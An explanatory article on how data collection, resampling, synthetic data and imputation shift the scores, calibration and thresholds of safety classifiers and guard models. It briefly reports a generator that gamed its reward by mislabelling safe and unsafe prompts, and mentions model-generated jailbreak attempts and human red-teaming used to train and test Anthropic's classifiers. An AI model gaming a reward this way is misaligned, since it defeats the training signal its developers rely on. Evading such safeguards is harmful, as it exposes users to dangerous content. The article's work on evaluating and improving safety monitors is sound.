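# How data preprocessing changes what a safety classifier learns

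## Scores, thresholds and rare harmful content

A safety classifier is a model that scores messages, accounts or another AI model's answers for harm, so that an operator can block them, send them to a human reviewer or let them through. Social platforms use these classifiers on users' posts. Most chat applications use them too, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

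Before training a safety classifier on labelled examples, builders decide which content to collect, fill in missing entries, discard some examples, and often change the ratio of harmful to safe ones. This preprocessing can move the decision boundary, the line between inputs the classifier treats as harmful and those it treats as safe. It can also make the classifier's scores inaccurate as probabilities. A builder who looks only at the usual test results may notice neither change.

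A reward model is closely related to a safety classifier. It learns to score answers from preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label marking the better one), and developers use its scores to train a language model. Developers also have to collect, label, filter and balance the reward model's training examples, so the same steps can distort what it learns.

### From a score to an action

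OpenAI's free moderation service produces a typical form of output. For each text or image, it returns one overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The scores run from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, such as harassment and instructions for self-harm. Each flag depends on a threshold, the score above which the system treats a case as harmful. OpenAI does not disclose its thresholds, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). Its developer guide, *Moderation*, suggests using the flag for a first decision and the scores for routing and review queues. An operator might block everything above 0.9, have a person review anything between 0.4 and 0.9, and let the rest through.

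Guard models, which are safety classifiers built on a language model, produce their scores in a roundabout way. The operator asks the model whether a prompt or answer is safe, and the model assigns a raw number z to each word it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the standard recipe, which keeps only the numbers for the two label words and rescales them to sum to one:

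score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The result looks like a probability. Whether it behaves like one is something to measure.

A moderation service can score messages accurately and still recommend the wrong action. In a study that a software company commissioned, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial moderation service on 2,332 synthetic messages about fraud, gambling harm and bullying. The service's risk score perfectly separated harmful from harmless English gambling messages, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. The failure came entirely from how the service turned scores into actions, so better training data would not have fixed it.

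### What happens to precision when harm is rare

Three rates describe a classifier at a fixed threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The first two look at harmful and safe cases separately, so the mix of the two does not matter to them. Precision does depend on the mix, through the base rate: the share of harmful cases in the stream the classifier will face in use. Writing π for the base rate,

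precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and give it 100,000 messages.

| Base rate | Harmful messages flagged | Safe messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 97.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

Every row uses the same classifier. It looks nearly perfect on a test set where half the messages are harmful, but when only one message in a thousand is harmful, a moderator has to open 23 flagged messages on average to find a harmful one.

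Tuzhykov's figures follow this pattern. On test sets with about as many harmful as harmless English messages, the service's precision was between 95.7% and 100% in the six categories. At a base rate of 1%, the study's lower bounds on precision range from 8.3% to 20.0%, depending on the category. These bounds use the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals and are low partly because the test was small. In three categories the service raised no false alarms, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English messages, so the true false alarm rate could still be 3.2%. Precision in those categories could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 100%. The harmless messages were also deliberately difficult, such as genuine bank warnings and scam messages with the harmful element edited out. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify, and the service flagged none of the 99 everyday messages in the set,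 so its precision in real use may well be far above the lower bounds. Confirming this would require a large sample of real traffic.

Base rates also differ between harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimated the frequency of exposure to each kind of harmful content by multiplying the rate at which language models failed to refuse requests for it by how often such requests occur in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Models refused requests for sexual content and violent extremism about equally often on benchmarks, but estimated exposure to sexual content was ten times higher because users ask for it much more often.

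Summary measures that ignore the proportions of harmful and harmless content can mislead badly. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the worst of them. At a base rate of 1%, a model that flags nothing is 99% accurate (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*). *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from an old set of mammography data, where a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy but always predicting the common class would have reached 97.68%.

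The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rewards over-flagging when almost all of a test set is harmful. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a Polish safety classifier and tested it on a benchmark in which 97% of the texts count as criminal. A program that flags every input as crime, and never flags any other category, scores 0.910 on F1 pooled over all categories. When they fitted their own classifier's thresholds on this benchmark, it flagged every safe text as crime.

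### Ranking

Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful cases above safe ones, regardless of the threshold. The common measure is ROC-AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random safe one, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC does not depend on the base rate of harmful content.

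PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Since precision depends on the base rate, so does PR-AUC, and a classifier that scores at random gets roughly the base rate itself. Textbooks and papers often recommend PR-AUC for rare classes on the ground that ROC-AUC flatters the model. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that this advice is wrong as a general rule. Their argument starts from two formulas, in which t runs over the scores of the harmful cases and FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t:

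ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

Apart from the fixed factor for the base rate, the two lines differ only by the division in the second. Few cases score above a high threshold, so a false alarm near the top of the ranking has a large effect on PR-AUC. Swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises PR-AUC more the closer the pair is to the top.

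PR-AUC suits a small review team that reads only the top of the queue. It suits a child-safety filter much less, because the serious errors there are harmful messages with low scores, which have very little effect on PR-AUC. McDermott and colleagues also prove that when one group's base rate is low enough, the correction that most raises PR-AUC will almost surely be in the other group. A team that picks its model by PR-AUC may therefore keep improving it for communities where abuse is common and neglect the rest. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, likewise see no grounds for calling ROC-AUC misleading under imbalance, though they add that it never fully describes a model's performance. For example, if a hospital divided every risk estimate by 100, ROC-AUC would not change, but no patient's estimate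 would be high enough to lead to surgery.

### Calibration

ROC-AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely scores match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the cases it scores 0.3 are harmful. Several measures of calibration are in use, and they detect different faults.

Two of them use the log-odds of a probability p, which is log(p / (1 − p)). The analyst takes test cases with known labels and fits a logistic regression of the label on the log-odds of the score:

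log-odds of harm = a + log-odds of score

log-odds of harm = a′ + b × log-odds of score

The calibration intercept is a, from the first line. It is negative when the scores are too high on average and positive when they are too low. The calibration slope is b, from the second line. It is below 1 when the scores are too extreme, meaning too close to 0 and 1, and above 1 when they are not extreme enough. Van Calster and colleagues calculate both for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women. The model ranked the women well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.91, and its slope of 0.93 was also good. But its estimates were too low on average. The intercept was 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than the estimates implied.

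To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the analyst sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Studies of guard models usually apply this to the model's confidence in its chosen label, harmful or safe, and compare it with how often the choice was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. It mixes calibration with discrimination and needs a reference point. A model that gives every case the base rate π has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 on a balanced set and 0.0099 at a base rate of 1%, so a score of 0.01 on harm that rare shows no skill. The same model has an ECE of zero when the analyst bins its probabilities of harm, so neither metric is very informative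 by itself.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found them poorly calibrated. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for answers, and several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. The study left out commercial moderation services because their scores cannot be read directly as probabilities.

An average can hide which class a model handles badly. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models and guard models on seven safety benchmarks, each rebalanced to about half harmful. One general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of benign items with high confidence. Another, OLMo-2-7B, had the lowest overall ECE in the main ranking but missed 54% of harmful items. Hu then divided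 each model's log-odds by a single constant fitted on held-out data. This cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions, which is good evidence that calibration and error rates are separate. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because scores that fit a half-harmful benchmark will be much too high where harmful content is rare.

### How costs fix the threshold

Once scores are calibrated, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Letting it through costs p × C(miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm), if right decisions cost nothing. Flagging is cheaper when

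p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1; if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. It can therefore be right to act on a message that is probably innocent, just as a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Surgeons reason this way about the ovarian tumours, where the usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one.

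The formula omits the base rate because a calibrated score already includes it. The formula doesn't work for uncalibrated scores. With such scores, changing the threshold can also have little effect. If nearly all scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 flag almost the same messages. Even with decent scores, limited data or a poor choice of model can make the theoretical threshold a bad choice. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, recommends testing several thresholds on validation data and choosing the one with the lowest total loss from errors. In its credit-scoring example, the best measured threshold was far from the theoretical 3/4.

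Whether a classifier is worth running also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Medical statisticians measure this with net benefit, which is the share of all cases that are correctly flagged minus t / (1 − t) times the share that are false alarms, where t is the threshold. A classifier's net benefit has to be higher than that of flagging everything and that of flagging nothing. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier in the table raises 2.2 false alarms per harmful message caught, so it beats flagging nothing only if a miss is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to be more than 22 times as bad.

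Hu compares whole models in a similar way. With λ for the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the cost per message is

R = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

When half the content is harmful and both kinds of error count equally, the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, has the lowest weighted error. When 5% or less is harmful, OLMo-2-7B does best because it raises few false alarms, even though it misses half the harmful content. Hu's comparison should also include a rule that flags nothing. At a base rate of 1%, with a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm (λ = 10), the published error rates give a weighted error per message of 0.15 for OLMo, 0.19 for Qwen and 0.10 for flagging nothing. Neither model would beat that rule at those settings without a different threshold.

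### What selection does to the odds

Training data are almost never a plain random sample of the stream. Somebody, or some rule, has kept certain examples and not others, and Bayes' rule gives the exact effect. Let p(x) be the true probability that content x is harmful. Let k1(x) be the probability that preparation keeps an example like x if it is harmful, and k0(x) the probability that it keeps one if it is safe. Among the examples that survive,

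P(harmful | x, kept) = k1(x) p(x) / [k1(x) p(x) + k0(x) (1 − p(x))]

P(safe | x, kept) = k0(x) (1 − p(x)) / [k1(x) p(x) + k0(x) (1 − p(x))]

Dividing the first line by the second removes the denominator:

odds in the training data = true odds × k1(x) / k0(x)

A model that fits its training data well learns the odds on the left. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, give the same derivation in logarithms, where selection adds log(k1/k0) to the true log-odds. They note that the derivation also holds when k1/k0 varies with x.

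If a rule selects on content alone, harmful and safe examples with the same content are equally likely to be kept. Then k1(x) = k0(x), the ratio is 1, and the odds that a given message is harmful don't change. If a team collects only messages containing certain insults, the harmful share of its data may rise from 1% to 40%, but a classifier can still learn the right probability for each collected message. However, its estimates will be noisy for content where the rule keeps few examples, and it will have to extrapolate to content the rule excludes entirely.

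*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) adds two conditions. First, the classifier's input must include whatever drove the selection. If a platform picks messages that users have reported, and the classifier sees only the text, then harmful messages are more likely to be selected than safe ones with the same wording, and the ratio is no longer 1. Second, the learning method matters. Zadrozny trained four kinds of classifier on census records after making people under 30 nine times as likely to be kept. For logistic regression, which models the odds directly, selection did less harm as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, got worse with more data.

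Selecting messages by label changes the odds that a classifier learns. In the simplest form of resampling, suppose a team takes a stream with a 1% base rate and keeps every harmful message but only one safe message in 99, so that the two classes are equal in number. The ratio k1/k0 is then 99 whatever the message says. A message with a 10% true probability of being harmful, or odds of 1 to 9, now has odds of 11 to 1 and a score of about 0.92. An operator who had chosen a threshold of 0.1 by weighing missed harmful messages against false alarms would have to raise it to about 0.92 to flag the same messages. Because all the odds rise by the same factor, the ranking and the ROC-AUC do not change, but the calibration intercept on the real stream would be −log 99, or about −4.6.

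If a model is too simple to fit the true odds, selecting training examples by label can reverse the direction of an effect it learns, as well as shift its scores. In a hypothetical example from Fithian and Hastie, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the model allows only one oatmeal effect for the whole population. Fitting the model to the whole population gives an estimate that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4, while fitting it to equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives an estimate that oatmeal cuts the odds by more than half.

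Many preparation rules remove messages at rates that depend on both content and label. Suppose a team drops every message on which its annotators disagreed, and among rough jokes this removes 80% of the safe ones but only 20% of the harmful ones. Harmful jokes are then kept at 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times the rate of safe ones, so a joke with a 20% true probability of being harmful gets a score of 50%. If the rule treats the two labels alike everywhere else, all other scores are right, so no single correction applied to every score can fix the error. The error appears only on messages that haven't been filtered by the rule. In a test set filtered the same way, half of the jokes that score 0.5 really are harmful, so the scores look correct.

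## Choosing which content to collect and label

A team first selects data when it decides which content its annotators will see. The simplest choice is a random sample of the stream. It has the same mix as real traffic, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the base rate, but the team has to label a lot of content to find enough examples of rare categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation service. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts, and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, a team that wants 1,000 examples of self-harm has to label about 2.5 million prompts.

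Language models have made labels much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had German TikTok comments labelled for hostility to immigrants, at about 8.3 cents per comment for crowdworkers and about a tenth of a cent for GPT-5.2. At those rates, 2.5 million labels would cost roughly $208,000 from people and $2,700 from the model. But if only 1,000 of those 2.5 million items were harmful, even a 1% false positive rate would add about 25,000 false alarms, and people would still have to check everything the model flagged.

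Labels taken from past moderation decisions contain the old system's mistakes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and judged 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe. By their standard, about one in six of those posts would be wrongly labelled "harmful". They also judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, and concluded that Bluesky's moderation misses some harmful content. A team that treats every unmoderated post as safe would train its classifier to miss the same kinds of content.

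Most teams therefore target harmful content more directly by searching for keywords, selecting examples with an existing classifier, or generating examples with a language model.

### Keyword sampling

Keyword sampling is cheap. The team searches for posts that contain known slurs and labels only those. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, describe its blind spot with three regions:

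- C1: hateful posts that contain no listed word
- C2: hateful posts that contain a listed word
- C3: harmless posts that contain a listed word

A keyword search collects C2 and C3 but never C1. One example of C1 is a tweet that mocks Republicans without using a slur.

Rahman and colleagues divide the number of hateful posts without a listed word by the number with one, and call the result relative coverage. A dataset collected purely by keyword scores 0% by definition, as four earlier datasets did. A fifth, which mixed keyword and random sampling, reached 10.4%, and their own reached 14.6%. To build it, they trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older datasets and ran them all on a large random sample of tweets. They kept every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold and labelled a random sample of those, of which about 14% were hateful. Because the older datasets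 were mostly keyword samples, this pool probably still contains too few hateful posts without a listed word.

They then trained three classifiers on 80% of the new dataset and tested them on the rest. The best one caught 65 of the 119 hateful tweets with hate words, but only 4 of the 15 without. It also wrongly flagged 17% of harmless tweets that contained a hate word, compared with 4% of those that did not. Fifteen tweets is a tiny sample, but the other two classifiers caught even fewer of them, one and two. One would expect both kinds of error from a classifier that relies on the hate words themselves.

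*NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) measures how much hate on Nigerian Twitter a keyword list would miss. Three annotators labeled each of about 30,000 randomly chosen tweets. Only 49 were hateful, or 0.16%, compared with 31% in the usual English hate speech datasets. The team also compiled a list of 89 hate words and 45 names of communities that are often targets. About 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of these terms, so a classifier trained only on tweets that match the list would have to extrapolate to nearly all of the hate.

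Searching within a few accounts creates a similar problem. Rahman and colleagues point to an older dataset in which 31% of the tweets were hateful, but one user had written 96% of the racist tweets and another had written 44% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on that dataset by learning to recognise how those two users write.

### Letting the current classifier choose

In active learning, a team trains a classifier on the labels it has, scores a large pool of unlabelled content, sends some of the items to annotators and retrains. One selection rule takes the items with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be harmful. Another takes the items with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least sure. OpenAI combined both rules with a random sample, so that part of its data would have the same mix of content as real traffic.

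Markov and colleagues compared this strategy with purely random sampling. For each strategy, they started with the same 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, scored 500,000 real prompts, used the strategy to pick about 2,000 of them, labelled these and added them to the training set. They tested every model on the same set of about 5,500 real prompts.

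Hateful content made up 0.17% of the randomly chosen examples and 3.09% of those chosen by active learning. In a set of 6,000 labeled examples, that is about 185 hateful examples instead of 10. Self-harm content made up 0.09% of the random examples and 1.85% of the actively chosen ones. About 40% of the actively chosen examples were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. After three rounds, PR-AUC was higher with active learning in every category, with improvements of up to ten times in rare ones. This is strong evidence because the test prompts came from real traffic and neither method had selected them.

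Active learning can also find harmful content that a keyword list misses. Tonneau and colleagues first trained a classifier on 1,607 tweets chosen by keyword. In each of 25 rounds, they then labelled 100 tweets from the top 10% of its scores and retrained it. The two samples had similar shares of hateful tweets, 31% for keywords and 25% for active learning. But 72.5% of the hateful tweets found by active learning contained no listed keyword, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample.

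To test whether this variety mattered, they cut the two samples to the same size and class mix and trained several classifiers on each. The classifiers trained on the active learning sample consistently did better on the random tweets. The advantage was especially large for models whose earlier training had not included African languages. Its size is uncertain, however, because the test included only 49 hateful tweets.

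Neither selection rule finds harmful content that the current classifier confidently scores as safe. On Nigerian Twitter, moderators who reviewed the top 1% of tweets by score would find 60% of the hateful ones, but would need to review the top 10% to find 76%. The remaining quarter, about 12 of the 49 hateful tweets, ranked below the top 10%. A rule that draws only from the top 10% would never select tweets like these for annotation. The random part of OpenAI's mixture could select them, but it would find them slowly.

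Selected data also make poor test data. Across the models that Tonneau and colleagues compared, average precision (an estimate of PR-AUC) was about 74% on held-out tweets from the selected samples and 21% on random tweets. The best model reached 34% on random tweets. Much of the drop comes from the lower base rate rather than worse ranking, but moderators still have to work with the lower precision. The order of the models stayed fairly stable, so the selected data were more useful for choosing a model than for estimating how well it would work.

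Active learning helps less when harm is already common in the pool. In a retrospective test on their own dataset, Rahman and colleagues found about 80% of the hateful tweets after labelling half the dataset. Random sampling would have found about 50%, so the gain was far smaller than OpenAI's. Hakimi and colleagues found no reliable gain from four active learning strategies. They had already used a language model to cut 277,902 comments to 25,974 that mentioned immigration, and GPT-5.2 labelled about a fifth of those as hostile.

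In that study, the first filter accounted for most of the success in finding harmful content, so its mistakes matter most. The researchers had GPT-5.2 check a sample of 500 excluded comments, and it found none about immigration. This is reassuring, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%. That would mean up to about 1,500 hostile comments among the roughly 252,000 excluded, compared with the 5,651 that GPT-5.2 labeled hostile in the pool. The two language models may also miss the same comments.

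The source of the labels can affect which examples a team selects in later rounds. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with confidence above 0.9, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since the classifiers trained on model labels had over six times as many examples. Whatever the cause, a team that reviews only uncertain cases would miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels. Even so, three of the four classifiers had higher F1 scores with GPT-5.2's labels than with human labels, at about a tenth of the cost.

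### How skewed collection teaches the wrong feature

A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful and safe examples in its training data, including patterns that exist only because of how the data was collected. For example, OpenAI's model flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. Markov and colleagues found that 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were harmful, and they suspect this caused the error. The labels could all have been right, but the sample had too few ordinary sentences about immigrants.

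They found the phrase by removing words from training examples as long as the model still gave a high harm score. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving the words that mattered most to the prediction. They estimate that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the model usually relied on sensible evidence. The other 3% included punctuation marks and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised.

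Human testers also found that the model had accidentally learned to give high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets. The error came from combining sources when one of them supplied much of the hateful text and also had a distinctive format. On a test set built from the same sources, this error would have raised the model's score.

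Language can act as the same kind of shortcut. The developers of HaloGuard, an open-weight guard model, wanted it to catch harmful prompts in many languages, so in an early design they translated their harmful examples and left the safe ones in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the classifier then treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. In the selection formula, safe examples in those scripts had no chance of being kept, so the odds that such text was harmful were infinite in the training data. The developers fixed this by translating the safe examples as well.

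Data from another country can be misleading too. Tonneau and colleagues tested a classifier trained on American posts and found that it gave very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting. The greeting contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur in English, so more examples from the same American source would not have helped.

### Synthetic examples

Language models can generate examples of harms that a team rarely sees, and the team can design those examples to stop a classifier from relying on a particular shortcut. An earlier version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the words "black women" as hateful. To correct such errors, Markov and colleagues filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made a hateful example, or a random object such as a black blanket, which made a safe one. In these examples, neither the insult nor the word "black"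 was enough on its own to predict the label.

They trained the model on three datasets and tested it on real prompts. The first had about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and the third added a further 60,000 labelled prompts from OpenAI's own traffic. These are the PR-AUC results for four of the eight categories:

| Category | Public data | Synthetic examples added | Real prompts added as well |
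|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples clearly helped with hate but did little for self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell. Labelled real prompts brought large gains in all four categories. The experiment doesn't show how much the real prompts would have helped without the synthetic ones, but it doesn't support the idea that generated text can replace a sample of the traffic.

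Markov and colleagues at OpenAI also found that adding synthetic data with noisy labels made their classifier worse. The synthetic set was twice as large as their labelled data, and its labels came from the prompts instead of from annotators. If a prompt asked for harmful text, the output counted as harmful. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but usually when there were very few real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that the noise did more harm in their case because they already had a large, carefully labelled dataset.

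Later work on guard models had a similar problem. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a generator on prompts that were difficult for a small classifier, then trained the classifier on 10,000 of the generator's outputs. They tested it on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot prompts. PR-AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks prompts, rose from 0.737 to 0.783, but F1, which measures its decisions at one threshold, fell from 0.686 to 0.572. Shifted scores would produce this pattern, in which case a new threshold might have recovered the loss.

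The team then rewarded the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. The generator earned the reward easily by labeling safe prompts "unsafe" and unsafe prompts "safe". After two rounds, PR-AUC had fallen to 0.694 and F1 to 0.470. A high error rate on generated examples can mean that the examples are hard or that their labels are wrong, and a reward based on error alone is the same in both cases.

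Generated prompts also tend to be too grammatical, explicit and similar in style, so a classifier may learn the generator's style. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by basing the style of each generated prompt on a real one. They also paired harmful prompts with safe prompts on the same topic and in similar vocabulary, such as a request for help with arson and a question about fire investigation. When they disguised prompts with role-play or code formatting, they disguised both harmful and safe ones so that the disguise would not predict the label.

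HaloGuard's final dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are safe but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary safe requests. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard classifier wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Benchmarks contain many borderline prompts, so the false positive rate on everyday traffic could be quite different.

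### Synthetic training data and real traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained guard models largely on synthetic data. They wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate examples of each. Their first prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version covering the same weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. A narrower version, limited to chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

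The team added many more categories of harmless content, but it also changed the thresholds and created more variants of its examples, so not all of this can be credited to the data. A separate experiment gives better evidence about the harmless examples. The researchers retrained the classifiers without the synthetic harmless data but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the synthetic harmless data improved detection of attacks by more than 40%.

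Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they affect the threshold, which the team sets to keep false alarms below a limit. If the classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the threshold has to be high, and more attacks score below it. Training on examples of innocent chemistry lowers those scores, so the team can use a lower threshold. Sharma and colleagues also saw false alarms fall in early tests when they found topics that the classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained.

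To get more training data, the team used a language model to invent new ways around its safeguards, but many of the resulting conversations never answered the dangerous question. Training on those conversations made the classifiers worse, so the team kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a real answer to the question.

The share of harmful examples in synthetic data is an arbitrary choice, and it can be very far from the share in real traffic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, but assumed that harmful prompts are a negligible share of actual traffic. A threshold chosen on such data could flag far too much real traffic. Sharma and colleagues instead set their thresholds partly by limiting the false positive rate on real conversations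 from WildChat.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial. That system also used a different design, in which a first classifier that needs little compute passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one, so the lower rate is not a measure of better training data. The flag rate also doesn't show how many attacks the system missed. To look for those, Anthropic had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system.

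## Filling in missing values and missing labels

Collected data nearly always have gaps. An account may have no phone number on file, and annotators may have checked a message for hate speech but not for self-harm. Most training methods need a value in every cell, so a team either drops the incomplete examples, which the next section covers, or fills in the blanks. Missing features matter most for classifiers that detect abusive accounts, which work from a table of facts about each user. Missing labels affect any classifier that covers several kinds of harm.

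### Why values are missing

Suppose a platform uses the age of each user's email address to help detect abusive accounts, but some accounts lack this value. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness:

- Missing completely at random: the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data. For example, a server fault wipes the field for one account in fifty.
- Missing at random: the chance of a gap depends only on data that the team has. For example, an old version of the app never asked for an email address, and the team knows which version each user has.
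- Missing not at random: the chance of a gap depends on the hidden value. For example, people with a day-old throwaway address avoid giving it.

Whether a value is missing can also depend on the outcome the model predicts, as when abusers leave a field blank because they are abusers. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) counts this as missing not at random, because nobody knows the outcome when the model is in use.

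### What mean imputation does to the scores

Imputation means filling in a missing value with a guess. The simplest version, mean imputation, uses the average of the values that are present. A missingness indicator is an extra yes-or-no feature that records whether the original value was missing.

Suppose 5% of accounts have no email age, and 10% of these are abusive. Another 20% have an email age close to the mean, and 0.5% of these are abusive. After mean imputation, a classifier without an indicator sees the two groups as alike, so the best it can do is give them all the same average risk:

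(5% × 10% + 20% × 0.5%) / 25% = 2.4%

A score of 2.4% is about a quarter of the true risk for accounts that lack the field and almost five times the true risk for the others. Out of 100,000 accounts, 5,000 lack the field, and 500 of those are abusive. If the team reviews every account with a predicted risk above 5%, it will find all 500 when the model has a missing-value indicator and none when it doesn't. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because 2.4% of the accounts that score 2.4% are abusive.

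The example assumes that the classifier can't tell a filled-in mean from a real value near it, but sometimes it can. If every gap is filled with 412.7 days, a flexible model can learn that exactly 412.7 means "missing". According to theory that Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) review in *Imputation for Prediction*, a flexible enough model with enough data can predict as well as possible after almost any fixed rule for filling gaps.

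*Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) includes a theorem that seems to conflict with this result. When the pattern of gaps carries information about the label, filling them in first can lower the best accuracy a classifier can reach under a fairness constraint, regardless of the imputation method or the amount of data. The difference between the two results probably depends on whether the filled-in values can still be recognised. A yes-or-no field has no spare value to stand for "missing", so gaps filled with "no" can't be told apart from real "no" values. Adding a missing-value indicator keeps that information but requires one more column.

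### Better guesses usually bring small gains

More elaborate methods predict each missing value from the account's other features. To measure how much this helps, Le Morvan and Varoquaux took 19 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and deleted 20% or 50% of the feature values completely at random. They filled the gaps with four methods, ranging from the mean to random forests, then trained three kinds of model on the filled-in data, with and without indicators.

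They scored both the filled-in values and the final predictions by R², the share of variation explained. Improving the R² of the filled-in values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest of the three models, an improvement of 0.3 raised the R² of the predictions by only about 0.0075. With half the values missing, 0.3 was about the gap between the worst and best imputation methods.

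More accurate guesses for missing values may not improve a model's predictions, for several likely reasons. A feature may be easy to reconstruct but useless for the prediction, and a flexible model can compensate for crude guesses. Even with very good guesses, the model has to learn a rule that works for every pattern of missing values.

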